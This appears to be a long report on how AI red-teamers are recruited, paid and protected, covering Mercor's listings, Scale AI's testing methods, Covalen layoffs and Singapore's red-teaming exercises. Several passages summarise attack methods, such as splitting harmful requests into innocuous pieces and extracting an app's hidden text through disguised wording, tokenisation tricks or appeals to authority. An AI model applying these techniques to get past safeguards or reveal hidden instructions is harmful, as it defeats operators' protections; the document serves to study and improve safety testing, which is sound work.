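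Mercor also has to verify her identity, partly because some remote workers use false ones. According to Mercor's *ID Verification* guide, she must upload a government identity document and record a short selfie video, and usually repeat both steps each time she accepts an offer. A separate background check covers her employment and education, and Mercor also lists criminal history among its checks. Contrary Research says the checks happen after a project has selected the applicant, but Mercor's current instructions require a background check before she joins a pool.

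The pool is a list of people Mercor can call on when a client needs them. According to Mercor's *Data Analysis Expert*, new projects start at short notice, so the company keeps one standing listing for each field. People who join are neither accepted nor rejected. Mercor contacts them when a project matches their background, which may take a week or several months. Because these applicants are already waiting, the developer can get testers quickly.

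Which pool an applicant joins also matters. When Mercor closed a red-teaming listing for Thai speakers, it directed applicants to the data analysis pool, which it said "covers the same expertise". It gave the same advice on its closed Tamil listing. But the pool covers business intelligence, data engineering, statistics and machine learning. A Thai journalist who followed the link after years of reporting on scam compounds could reasonably conclude that Mercor no longer wanted her.

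If a project suits the investigator, Mercor invites her to a listing that gives the client, hours and rate, and the hiring decision comes at that stage. She then signs the terms of work and a confidentiality agreement, in which she also gives up her rights to what she produces. She also completes a tax form and installs Insightful, a program that Mercor requires for tracking its contractors' work on a computer. She can then log her hours, and Mercor pays her weekly.

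### What two listings ask for

Two Mercor listings from 2026 show how much a vendor's job description matters. The Telugu listing, *AI Safety Expert*, as it appeared on a Toronto job board, requires applicants to be fluent in English and Telugu, to have red-teamed before, and to be able to explain risks to technical and non-technical people. Their red-teaming experience can be in attacking AI, in cybersecurity or in "socio-technical probing", which roughly means testing how people and a system affect each other. Skill in psychology, acting or writing is an advantage.

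This would find someone who can attack a model in Telugu and describe what happened. That is useful because a model may grant a request in Telugu that it refuses in English, and an English-speaking tester would miss this. But the listing doesn't require applicants to have lived in India recently or to know anything about crime there. A software engineer in Toronto who learned Telugu from her parents and once worked in computer security could meet every requirement without having heard of digital arrest. The bank investigator in Hyderabad, who knows a great deal about it, would not qualify for lack of red-teaming experience.

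Mercor appears to use the same text for many languages. Its *AI Safety Experts*, for English and Odia, a language of eastern India, asks for native fluency and lists experience of testing for disinformation or harassment as a useful extra. A listing for English and Swedish, which a Canadian government job site carried as *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), has almost identical duties and requirements but offers more than twice the hourly rate. A common template lets a vendor recruit in a new language within hours, but only the language is adapted, even though frauds also differ from place to place.

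The *AI Safety Red Teamer* listing is open to people in most of Europe and the United States, and Mercor has much stricter requirements. Applicants need a relevant degree and at least five years' professional experience in a field such as AI safety, trust and safety, cybersecurity, investigative journalism or life sciences. They must also have designed attacks on AI models or evaluated advanced ones. The work covers subjects including fraud, misinformation and political content.

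A reporter who had spent years tracing arms dealers in the Balkans could be an excellent hire under these terms, as could someone who had removed romance scammers from a dating site, provided they had also tested AI models. But applicants need only one of the listed fields, so a biologist with the right AI experience would qualify without knowing anything about fraud. Mercor names no language other than English, the language of the advertisement. Policing is not listed, although an officer might argue that it is related. Mercor's standard terms also say that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer, so a serving detective would presumably be unable to draw on her current cases.

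Mercor's listing for people with investigative experience was not open to applicants in India, and its listing for Telugu speakers did not require investigative experience. Clients may have asked for exactly this, and Mercor may set further requirements when it invites people to particular projects. But a developer that wants someone who knows fraud in Hyderabad would have to say so in its order, and might have to accept a person who has never attacked a chatbot and needs a few days' training.

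### Prompt writers and expert judges

One person doesn't have to do all the work. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI divides the work when testing whether a model would help someone attack a computer system.

Scale first writes down what it will test and how it will score the results. In this case, the test covers eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. People with experience of breaking into systems then try to get the model's help under controlled conditions. Graders score each request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply can make a dangerous request look innocent. They then score the reply by asking what the user would still have to supply to do harm. The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. When the model works as an agent that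 writes and runs its own code, Scale has cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous.

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. Another language model judged the replies, counting a reply as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. Even with one reply per prompt, there would have been about 11,000 replies, far too many for a few specialists to read. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had the highest violation rate, at 44% of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

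The figures are good evidence that models differ widely on the same requests, but weaker evidence of what a patient criminal could obtain, because each prompt was a single message. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so Scale scores whole conversations in its fuller tests.

A vendor could divide the work of a fraud test in much the same way. Telugu speakers could write and vary the requests, software could sort the replies, and an investigator could judge the difficult ones. She would be a good person to ask Scale's question about what the user would still need. A grader who knew only Telugu might think the polite notice to a bank customer would help a gang very little, since the gang would still need bank accounts, a forged warrant and a convincing caller. The investigator would know that an established gang already has these and might lack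 only someone who writes good official Telugu.

This arrangement would save a scarce expert's time, but it could bring her in only after others had listed the dangers, as with OpenAI's threat models. Scale avoided this problem in a test of dangerous chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that US government specialists helped set the test's scope and question categories. An investigator could do the same for a fraud test in an afternoon, before anyone wrote a prompt.

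### Objections and the vendors' answers

Buyers cannot easily see who did the testing. Amazon's report names the companies Amazon hired, but not the testers or the subjects each company covered. Amazon may know more than it published. But a developer that buys a finished test can usually judge only the vendor's report, and a well-written report on Indian fraud might come from an experienced investigator or from someone who spent a few hours reading news stories.

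Mercor checks identities and backgrounds, which is a reasonable defence against impostors. These checks can confirm that a woman worked for a bank from 2015 to 2023, but not that she understands the frauds of 2026. Scale's description of its ten red-teamers is more useful to a buyer. It covers their backgrounds, how Scale chose them and how they checked one another's work. Three safety specialists had to agree before a reply counted as highly harmful. The description doesn't link backgrounds to names, so other vendors could publish the same details without exposing their workers, and buyers could require this in their contracts.

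Vendors also profit from the risks they describe. Oathout and colleagues open with the technology failures of November 2026, which grounded flights across the United States and cut off bank customers. They acknowledge that neither AI nor a cyberattack was to blame, then ask the reader to imagine the same week "caused on purpose". Johnston's article includes a table in which Alice's product beats an in-house team in every row. In early 2024, Mercor reportedly billed clients about 35% more than it paid its contractors, so it earns more when a client decides it needs more testing.

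Payment can also bias a vendor in the developer's favor, because the developer under test usually pays for the work. In its account of red-teaming Amazon's Nova Premier, Alice says the results positioned Nova as safer than its competitors. That may be true, but a vendor that wants another contract has a reason to publish such a result and little reason to publish an unfavorable one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence and the quality of its science.

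Alice says its outside position addresses bias because its testers don't share the assumptions of the people who built the model. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address the bias that could come from being paid by the client. Scale's scoring is a better answer because it also counts a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. A vendor that only wanted to frighten its clients wouldn't need this rule. A developer could reduce the problem further by giving the same task to two vendors and comparing their findings, although it would pay twice.

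A third objection is that short projects lose what testers learn. Mercor's terms allow it to extend, shorten or end a project early, and its Odia listing seeks people who "thrive on moving across projects and customers". An investigator may need a week to learn how a particular model avoids awkward requests. If the project ends the next day, she takes that knowledge with her, and her confidentiality agreement may stop her from using it for anyone else.

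Vendors respond by keeping records. Mercor tells its red-teamers to document attacks so that others can repeat them. Alice says its Rabbit Hole grows every day as new tactics appear, and the ten people on Scale's team worked full-time, side by side, and developed methods together. These measures are sensible, and a good record of an attack can be useful for years. But the record often stays with the vendor, and a developer can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to quality. After Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025, Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale.

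A record also can't replace the investigator's ability to call a former colleague and ask what the gangs are doing this month. Sacra expects red teaming to become continuous, which would give vendors a reason to bring the same people back. A developer could also pay to reserve the investigator for a few days every quarter. Without that arrangement, she has no reason to keep the time free, and the next project may go to whoever in the pool answers first.

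## Pay, contracts and job security: the case for stronger protection

Developers don't pay for the months an investigator spends waiting for a project, which may then go to whoever answers first. People who put fair pay and secure contracts first think developers have passed many such costs on to testers, and that social media companies did the same to an earlier group of workers.

### The precedent of content moderation

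Gillespie and colleagues argue that red teaming is repeating the history of content moderation, the work of checking social media posts and removing those that break the rules. The early platforms didn't anticipate what users would post, and they first relied on their own engineers and other employees, who followed the rule of thumb, "Feel bad? Take it down." These employees often underestimated harms to women and racial minorities. The platforms also came to depend on outsourced workers, many of whom couldn't describe their working conditions because of non-disclosure agreements. By the time the public took much notice, moderators had reported lasting trauma and some had sued.

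AI companies seem to be going the same way. They started with their own staff and a few invited experts, and they increasingly send the work to vendors, often overseas. The work also covers much the same harms, from hate speech and terrorism to human trafficking. The essay warns that outsourced red-teamers can expect fewer legal protections, worse conditions, less secure jobs and little chance of a career. It also notes that people tend to use "red-teaming" as a verb, which makes it easy to discuss the work without mentioning the workers.

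Gillespie and colleagues dispute the argument that these conditions are a passing problem because software will soon take over the work. They say that people have long described data work as temporary, and that somebody is doing it now in any case. They add that partial automation can make conditions worse for the remaining workers, because a company that believes it has automated the job may spend less on looking after them.

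All four authors work at Microsoft Research. They present the essay as a set of observations from earlier studies, and they did not survey red-teamers for it. Their argument is an analogy, so its strength depends on the evidence that vendors now treat red-teamers the way platforms once treated moderators.

Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, needed people fluent in Tigrinya and Amharic, two languages of Ethiopia, and hired a man named Abrha who had just fled the war there. Noema's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future* reports that he spent eight hours a day, five days a week, moderating material that came mostly from that war, and at least once from a bombing in his home town. Sama hired him for his languages, but he also knew the places and the insults. A recruiter looking for people who understand a local crime will meet others like him, including some of the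 crime's victims.

Secrecy and the threat of relocation have made it hard for moderators to improve their position. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) describes non-disclosure agreements with harsh penalties for speaking out. It also reports that after moderators sued in Kenya, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where conditions were even worse. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, the campaign group Foxglove complained that two Facebook moderators had received messages reasserting their duty of secrecy shortly before a parliamentary hearing in Ireland.

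A developer has a good reason to keep a working attack secret, but that reason does not apply to hourly rates, unpaid waiting or the length of breaks. A contract could easily forbid testers to reveal the attack while leaving them free to discuss how the company treats them.

Work that depends on knowledge of local crime should be harder to relocate. A developer that needs to know which frauds are circulating in Nairobi can't find out by opening an office in Accra. But this gives testers bargaining power only if the developer has asked for that knowledge. If it has asked only for fluent Swahili, the vendor can hire in several countries.

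### What the same work pays

Mercor's 2026 listings are unusually easy to compare directly because the company reuses one job description for many languages. It offered $20 to $22 an hour for testing in English and Telugu, and the same for Marathi (the main language of the state around Mumbai), Odia, Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu. Mercor's *AI Adversarial Specialist* (2026), the listing for English and Swedish, offered $48 to $62, and the range was the same for Finnish. The midpoints are $21 and $55, so testers in the two Nordic languages could expect about 2.6 times as much.

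The duties and main requirements are nearly identical, even in their wording. The Finnish listing, as one job board displayed it, also lists experience of attacking machine-learning systems as a requirement, while the Marathi listing only prefers it, but the board may have sorted the text differently. The Telugu and Swedish listings have no such difference to explain the gap.

Location doesn't seem to explain the difference in pay either. Job boards placed both the Telugu and the Swedish listing in Toronto, and the Marathi and Finnish ones in the United States. This suggests pay followed language more than location, although boards may fill in locations automatically. The Canadian government's site, for instance, lists the Swedish job as "on site" in Toronto, while the advertisement it reproduces describes the work as remote. The advertisements themselves are better evidence, since they name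 a language and a rate and give the location only as "remote". They show what Mercor offered, but particular projects may have paid different rates.

The table compares these rates with pay for better-paid work. For salaried jobs, the hourly figure is the annual salary divided by 2,080 hours, which is 40 hours a week for 52 weeks.

| Work | Main requirements | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace testing in English and Telugu or Marathi | Fluency, red-teaming experience | $20–22 |
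| Marketplace testing in English and Swedish or Finnish | Fluency, red-teaming experience | $48–62 |
| Marketplace testing of fraud, political content and other sensitive subjects | Degree, five years' professional experience, experience with AI models | $70–84 |
| Salaried specialist in chemical weapons or in fraud at Anthropic | Several years in the field | About $118–137 |
| Salaried researcher in biological and chemical risks at OpenAI | Specialist expertise | About $142–214 |

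Anthropic's fraud analyst therefore earns about six times the Telugu rate. The jobs are not equal, since the analyst has broader duties and is responsible for the results all year. But the difference in pay is larger than the table shows, because the analyst's 2,080 hours include paid holidays and contractors have no guarantee of full-time work. At $21 an hour, a full year would pay $43,680, but a contractor who got 150 hours of projects would earn $3,150, with nothing for the weeks in between.

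The third row is a closer comparison for the former bank investigator in Hyderabad, because Mercor was paying for professional experience in that job. The midpoint of $77 is 40% above the Nordic rate and nearly four times the Telugu rate. But she could not have applied from India, however much experience she had.

### Is the difference fair?

Differences in living costs, the usual defence, are a reasonable argument for setting pay by where people live, as many employers do, but a poor one for setting it by language. Twenty-one dollars buys far more in Hyderabad than in Stockholm, so identical pay would leave the Indian tester much better off. But a Telugu speaker in Toronto pays the same rent as a Swedish speaker there. A vendor might use language as a rough guide to where applicants live for convenience, but Mercor presumably knows the country from its identity checks and tax forms.

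Supply is a better explanation. Telugu has many times more native speakers than Swedish, and buyers pay less for almost anything that is plentiful. A vendor that paid far above the market rate could lose contracts to a cheaper one.

But a developer worried about digital arrest scams needs people who speak Telugu and have also traced money through a gang's mule accounts, and there are very few of them. If scarcity sets the price, they should earn more than a Swedish speaker with no special knowledge of crime. A listing that offers $20 to $22 to anyone fluent pays only for the language, and an investigator may well decide not to apply. The developer would then get competent translators and wrongly conclude that nobody better was available.

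Defenders can also argue that people take these jobs freely because they are better than the alternatives. In Hyderabad, $21 an hour is probably well above what most employers pay. Scale AI makes a weaker version of this defence. The French news agency AFP reports that the company says it pays at least the minimum wage in each country where it operates. The minimum wage is a low standard for people who must imagine crimes convincingly in two languages. The defenders' general point is still sound, because banning low-paid projects could leave some testers worse off. It shows that testers gain something from the work, but they can still get an unfair share of the gains.

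Under the principle of equal pay for equal work, two people who do the same job to the same standard for the same client should get the same money. The purpose of a safety test is to prevent harm, so its results can be worth as much in India as in Sweden, even if Swedish customers bring the developer more revenue. Digital arrest and related crimes have cost Indians billions of rupees, so a flaw that helps the gangs is expensive for victims even if the developer loses few subscriptions.

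A vendor could follow this principle without paying everybody Stockholm wages. It could adjust pay for where a person lives, then add a premium for proven knowledge of a crime, wherever that person lives. If the Toronto locations are right, existing practice is hard to defend by either residence or knowledge, since two neighbours could earn very different sums for the same tasks.

Raising the lower rate would also be cheap for a developer. Paying a Telugu tester the Nordic midpoint for 100 hours would add about $4,600 to the bill, including Mercor's reported markup of about 35%. A large project with many testers would cost more. Labelling data for training often takes thousands of hours, but a fraud test may need an investigator for only two weeks.

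### Covalen

Hourly rates are a poor guide to what happens when the work stops. The most detailed recent case is in Dublin, where the outsourcing company Covalen moderates content and trains AI for Meta. Covalen belongs to CPL, a large recruitment company that is part of the Japanese group Outsourcing Inc. Covalen's workers are employees with ordinary contracts, so they have more legal protection than anyone in Mercor's pool. Covalen calls many of them "annotators", but part of their work is plainly red teaming.

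In July 2025 an investigation found Covalen's workers pretending to be suicidal people or paedophiles so that Meta's Llama model would learn to refuse such users, according to The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*. The workers also said Covalen had cut their meal entitlements and wellness break time. Meta replied that it requires outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, including access to mental health resources. A woman who spent 14 months as an annotator later told the Irish Examiner, in *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*, that she wrote both prompts and answers for the models on subjects including self-harm and child exploitation, and that trainers had to "think like a predator".

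Another Covalen project tested other companies' chatbots. *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, The Next Web's summary of a WIRED investigation, says hundreds of workers created accounts for imaginary teenagers and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about subjects such as suicide, drugs and sex. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know about the tests, and their terms of service forbid such testing.

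Meta called the testing "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it does not train its models on such comparisons. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, disagreed that a long project using fake children's accounts was standard. Two lawyers who reviewed examples thought the material was not illegal, but some of the workers had feared that they might be creating or storing abuse material. A worker with that fear needs to be able to stop and get advice, and one with little job security may not feel able to do either.

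Covalen cut jobs in two rounds. In November 2025 it told about 420 people, including more than 310 annotators, that their jobs were at risk. One of them said that managers had praised the project's work at a meeting two weeks earlier. By early January Covalen had moved 108 people to other work, which left roughly 300 redundancies. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that the people Covalen kept were said to be mainly those with longer service or "in-demand European languages". Many Asian workers had received no help with the work permits and visas that depended on their jobs. As at Mercor, some languages seem to have had a much higher market value than others.

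On 27 April 2026 Covalen announced that another 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation. The Journal reports that managers cited "business conditions" and stressed that performance was not the reason. The project with the imaginary teenagers was still active six days earlier. Eurofound, the European Union agency that studies working conditions, attributes the second round to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers for moderation in its factsheet *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026).

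Covalen offered only the severance that Irish law requires. CWU's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026), from the Communications Workers' Union, gives the formula as two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one more week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Workers with less than two years' service get nothing. About 400 people in the second round fell short of two years, 58 of them by a few weeks, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike*. Accenture and Genpact, two other outsourcing firms, had offered their departing workers more than the minimum. CPL made a profit of €26.1 million in 2024 but warned late in 2025 that it would have to restructure.

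Meta was cutting its own Irish staff in the same weeks, on much better terms. It guaranteed them 16 weeks' basic pay plus two weeks for each year of service, and extended their health insurance. It also offered help with immigration and finding work, as reported in The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026). The union says AI workers in outsourcing firms earn about €32,000 a year on average, or roughly €15 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. Someone on that salary with three years' service would get €4,200 from Covalen, compared with 22 weeks' pay, about €13,500, under Meta's formula.

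Another rule bars workers who leave one Meta contractor from working on Meta projects at another for at least six months. Workers said some had lost job offers because of it. Industry sources told The Irish Times that such rules are standard and that people remain free to work for other contractors on other clients' projects. The union responds that much of the available work is for Meta.

The rule can be much harsher for migrants. Someone in Ireland on a general employment permit who loses their job has six months to find another, and then needs a new permit, which costs €1,000 for two years. A specialist in training Meta's models could therefore spend all six months barred from the jobs that suit her best. Meta also loses out, because it turns away people who have spent a year or more learning how its models fail.

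The union went on strike in January and again in May. It wanted better severance, recognition as the workers' representative and an end to the six-month rule. A committee elected by its members also asked what Covalen receives from Meta when Meta cuts a contract. This is a sensible question for any outsourced worker, because the client can end the job but has no direct duty to pay severance. Workers complained that Covalen refused to deal with Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission or the Labour Court, which help settle disputes. They also resented the government's response. The Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action* reports that the enterprise minister had told Meta's own staff that "the Government will have your back". The union said its requests on behalf of Covalen's larger group had gone unanswered.

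Covalen said it respected the right to strike and was committed to talking directly with its employees. RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* quotes the company as saying that it followed the required processes and that all employees could use its assistance programme. Meta said it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on vendors. It said people would always help review the most severe cases, such as threats to children.

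Much of this account comes from the union and from people who were losing their jobs, and both had reason to stress the worst of it. But nobody disputes the severance terms or the six-month rule. Covalen could also comply fully with severance law and still lay off hundreds of people without severance pay. So the usual remedy of making contractors employees would not have been enough here.

Because they were employees, though, the Covalen workers knew one another, so they could elect a committee, stand outside parliament together and embarrass a minister. Mercor's contractors work alone and at different hours, usually without knowing who else is on the project. If Mercor ends a project early, as its terms allow, they get no consultation period or severance.

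### Organising in Kenya, suing in California

Some workers are trying to organise despite lacking secure jobs. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI data company, then work a second shift writing messages to lonely strangers as the human behind AI "companions". He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The association wants higher pay, better mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, according to Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, published by the technology publication 404 Media. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories.

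Many of these workers earn only a few dollars a day, so Mercor's Telugu rate would look generous. Most of them label data, and only some of the work resembles red teaming. But many people in Nairobi have this experience, and a vendor looking for someone who knows Kenyan fraud would probably start with them. If previous employers treated them badly and barred them from discussing their work, they may be reluctant to take the job or unable to describe the experience that qualifies them.

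In the United States, six people who had worked through Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, sued the company in January 2025 (Schuster v. Scale AI), according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. They say the company had them hold long conversations with AI models about suicide, violence and child abuse without enough warning or support, and that they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder as a result. They are suing for negligence and under California's unfair competition law. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, notes that they also allege "moral injury", lasting distress from acting against one's own values, and "institutional betrayal", meaning that the company failed people who depended on it.

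Scale AI would not discuss the case with AFP. It said that it always warns workers about sensitive subjects, lets them stop a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. These would be good safeguards if they worked as described, but whether they did is one of the main points in dispute.

In 2025 Epstein Becker Green described the case as still before the federal court in northern California. In a separate dispute over pay, workers in California said that Scale AI had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. Scale disputed this, and a state court has since given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement. It covers people who worked for Scale or two related channels while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a page on the law firm's website, mentions the suit over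 disturbing prompts as a separate case and reports no outcome for it. The settlement is evidence that misclassification claims can cost a company money, but not that a court would or wouldn't hold a vendor responsible for psychological harm.

California's rules help explain why the pay claims were strong enough to settle. The state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, one of which is that the worker runs an independent business. A retired detective who advises several banks might run one, but someone who logs in to a single platform every morning and does whatever task appears probably doesn't.

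### What new laws would change

Two new sets of rules deal directly with work that people get through online platforms. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on such work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for platform work, including on pay, health and safety, social security and the use of software to manage people. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* says the convention also deals with online freelancing and data work, although most public discussion of platform work is about drivers and couriers.

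A marketplace contractor should benefit from the convention because it applies to platform workers whatever their legal status, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains. A vendor could not escape it simply by calling someone self-employed. However, a legal analysis, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, notes that some provisions let countries adapt the protections to different kinds of worker. The convention also binds only the countries that ratify it, so the investigator in Hyderabad would gain little until India did so and wrote the rules into its own law. Even then, the rules might be difficult to enforce against a company in San Francisco.

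The European Union's Platform Work Directive has more force. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and Ireland's Department of Enterprise expected Ireland to meet that deadline (*EU Directives Transposition Table June 2025*, 2025). The directive creates a "rebuttable presumption" of employment, so where the facts suggest a platform controls the work, the platform has to prove the worker is not an employee. It also restricts how platforms may use software to manage people and what they may do with personal data, as Arthur Cox's *A Deep Dive into the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) sets out.

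It is hard to predict how a court would classify a Mercor tester. Mercor requires tracking software, and its listings tell testers to follow set categories and playbooks, which looks like control. But testers also choose their own hours and work independently, so they look more like freelancers in those respects. Countries may also apply the presumption differently. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, warned before the deadline that it was uncertain how member states would implement the rules.

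The directive protects people who do platform work inside the European Union, even if the platform is elsewhere. A Swedish-speaking tester in Stockholm could therefore gain the presumption of employment, while a Telugu-speaking tester in Hyderabad with the same duties could not. The Stockholm tester already earns 2.6 times as much, so developers could widen the gap between testers just by obeying the law in each place. This isn't a reason to oppose the directive, since the European Union can't write India's labour law.

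Neither law would have helped the workers at Covalen much. They were already employees, and Covalen, an outsourcing company whose staff worked in an office, is probably not a digital labour platform under either law. The workers needed higher minimum severance, a requirement that the company negotiate with their union, and a limit on Meta's six-month rule. The union has asked the Irish government for changes on all three.

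Stronger protection could make outsourced testers more expensive and lead developers to use fewer of them and automate more of the work. Meta is already moving in that direction without any new law. The risk is greatest for large, repetitive projects, where wages are most of the cost. It is much smaller for the investigator, because her two weeks of work are a minor expense and building software to replace her would require getting her knowledge from someone.

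A retired detective with a pension might prefer two weekends of testing to a permanent post, and rules designed for full-time staff could make her too much trouble to hire. Employee status would help her less than a contract with a rate that reflects her experience, pay for training and for time she keeps free, and a minimum fee if the client cancels. A developer could require these terms of its vendors now, in the same document that sets out which languages it wants.

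## Does who is hired decide what is found?

Paying an investigator more makes sense only if she finds dangers that cheaper testers would miss. Supporters of local hiring believe she will. Their argument that gaps in recruitment lead to gaps in testing is plausible, but some of its steps have much better evidence than others.

### From a hiring gap to a coverage gap

A coverage gap is a language, region or type of harm that testing has missed or barely touched. It can begin before anyone advertises a job. A developer's staff list the threats that worry them, as OpenAI's did when planning its campaigns, and then recruit people who know about those threats. If none of them has heard of digital arrest, in which a scammer poses as a police officer on a video call, they may just list "fraud" and advertise only for fluent Telugu speakers. The recruits then write tests based on what they know, and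 could write a hundred good tests about phishing emails and none about digital arrest.

Reusing the tests makes the gap last. Developers keep good tests and run them on later models because this takes little effort and lets them compare one model with the next. When a model gets a good score for fraud, staff have little reason to look for a fraud investigator next time. CSET notes that a developer's early predictions also influence what it decides to do after the exercise, so a blind spot in those predictions can affect those decisions too.

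Academic researchers can have the same blind spots. None of the 22 researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red-teaming language models with experts from outside computer science. One of them, who was working abroad, struggled to decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law in his home country was different, and a local lawyer could have quickly cleared this up.

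A calculation with invented numbers shows how much recruitment could matter. Suppose each of 20 general testers has a 2% chance of recognising a particular local fraud in a model's answers. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the group finds it about 33% of the time. Two specialists with a 50% chance each would find it 75% of the time. The developer would need 69 general testers to do as well as the two specialists.

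This assumes independence, meaning that one tester's success or failure doesn't change another's chance of success. But general testers who work in the same office and read the same briefing will tend to miss the same things. At the extreme, if either all 20 recognise the fraud or none do, the group's chance is 2%, the same as one person's. Specialists' knowledge can overlap too. Two detectives from one Hyderabad unit may have worked the same cases, so a developer would probably do better to hire one detective and one bank investigator. If the instructions leave out fraud, both groups will probably miss it.

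The result also depends heavily on the 2% and the 50%, which are guesses. If each general tester had a 10% chance of finding the fraud, a group of 20 would find it 88% of the time, more often than the specialists would.

### Singapore's two exercises

Some of the most detailed public evidence on local testers comes from Singapore, where a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has run two large exercises. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the first. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries met in Singapore to test four models for cultural bias: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Most were experts in language, society or culture, and few knew much about AI. In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA and its partner, Humane Intelligence,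 told testers to write as ordinary users would, so none of them posed as criminals.

Testers flagged the answers they thought were biased, and trained annotators decided whether to accept each one. These are the results from the in-person event:

| Language of the test | Answers flagged | Answers accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

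Regional languages therefore produced 69.4% of the 1,335 accepted answers and English 30.6%. Online, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104 flagged answers.

IMDA takes the split as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills affected it. The percentages also count only the answers that testers chose to flag, so they don't show how often a model failed per question. IMDA's affiliates graded the English answers and a different annotator in each country graded the regional ones, so a difference in strictness could explain part of the gap. The models also did not do significantly worse in Mandarin or Hindi than in English.

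Testers needed only one prompt for 86.1% of the accepted answers. But the scoring gave three points for success with one prompt and one point for success with three, and it discouraged longer attempts. The figure shows that biased answers were easy to get. It provides little evidence about what a patient tester would find in a long conversation.

The preparation for the event is better evidence about hiring. IMDA began with categories based on an American test of social bias. At workshops before the event, Indian testers added caste and ranked it as their top concern. Vietnamese testers pointed out that prejudice in their country often favours older people over younger ones, the reverse of the usual Western concern. IMDA put such cases in a category called "unique challenges". In the regional languages, 77.3% of the flagged answers in this category were accepted, the highest share of any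 category. In English, the share was 44.3%, the lowest. The regional figure is based on only 119 flagged answers, so it may partly reflect chance. Still, a team recruited entirely in California might not have thought of the category.

One Thai tester gave a model a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. A reviewer who didn't know the idiom could easily have approved the answer.

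The second exercise, in January 2026, brought more than 80 people from 14 countries to Singapore to test for data leakage. They tried to make simulated apps reveal hidden text, with seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. Partner institutes nominated the testers, whose backgrounds included AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded with each type of attack:

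| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the purpose of the request | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting the way the app breaks text into pieces | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or other social conventions | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

Only the second type shows a very large gap, and the English apps did worse on social conventions. This is awkward for supporters of local hiring, since a local tester should have the greatest advantage on social conventions. One possible explanation is that a model that can't interpret a local form of deference isn't affected by it either.

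In the most striking result, one tester extracted the hidden text at the first attempt in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, but needed 58 attempts in English. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, reports that the English extraction took 1.09 hours and the Khmer one was instant.

This was one person's experience, and IMDA's two accounts of it differ. According to the full report, the tester asked the same simple question in both languages, but according to the earlier summary, the English success needed an argument about the app's own instructions. The full report also shows the same Khmer question failing when only the hidden text had changed, so the instant success may have been partly luck. A fair comparison would require asking the question many times in each language.

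In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), IMDA's Darshini Ramiah says the organisers cannot definitively identify which wording or sentence patterns were responsible for the differences between languages. Her colleague Lin Wanxuan suggests that the chatbots may have been trained on too little regional data.

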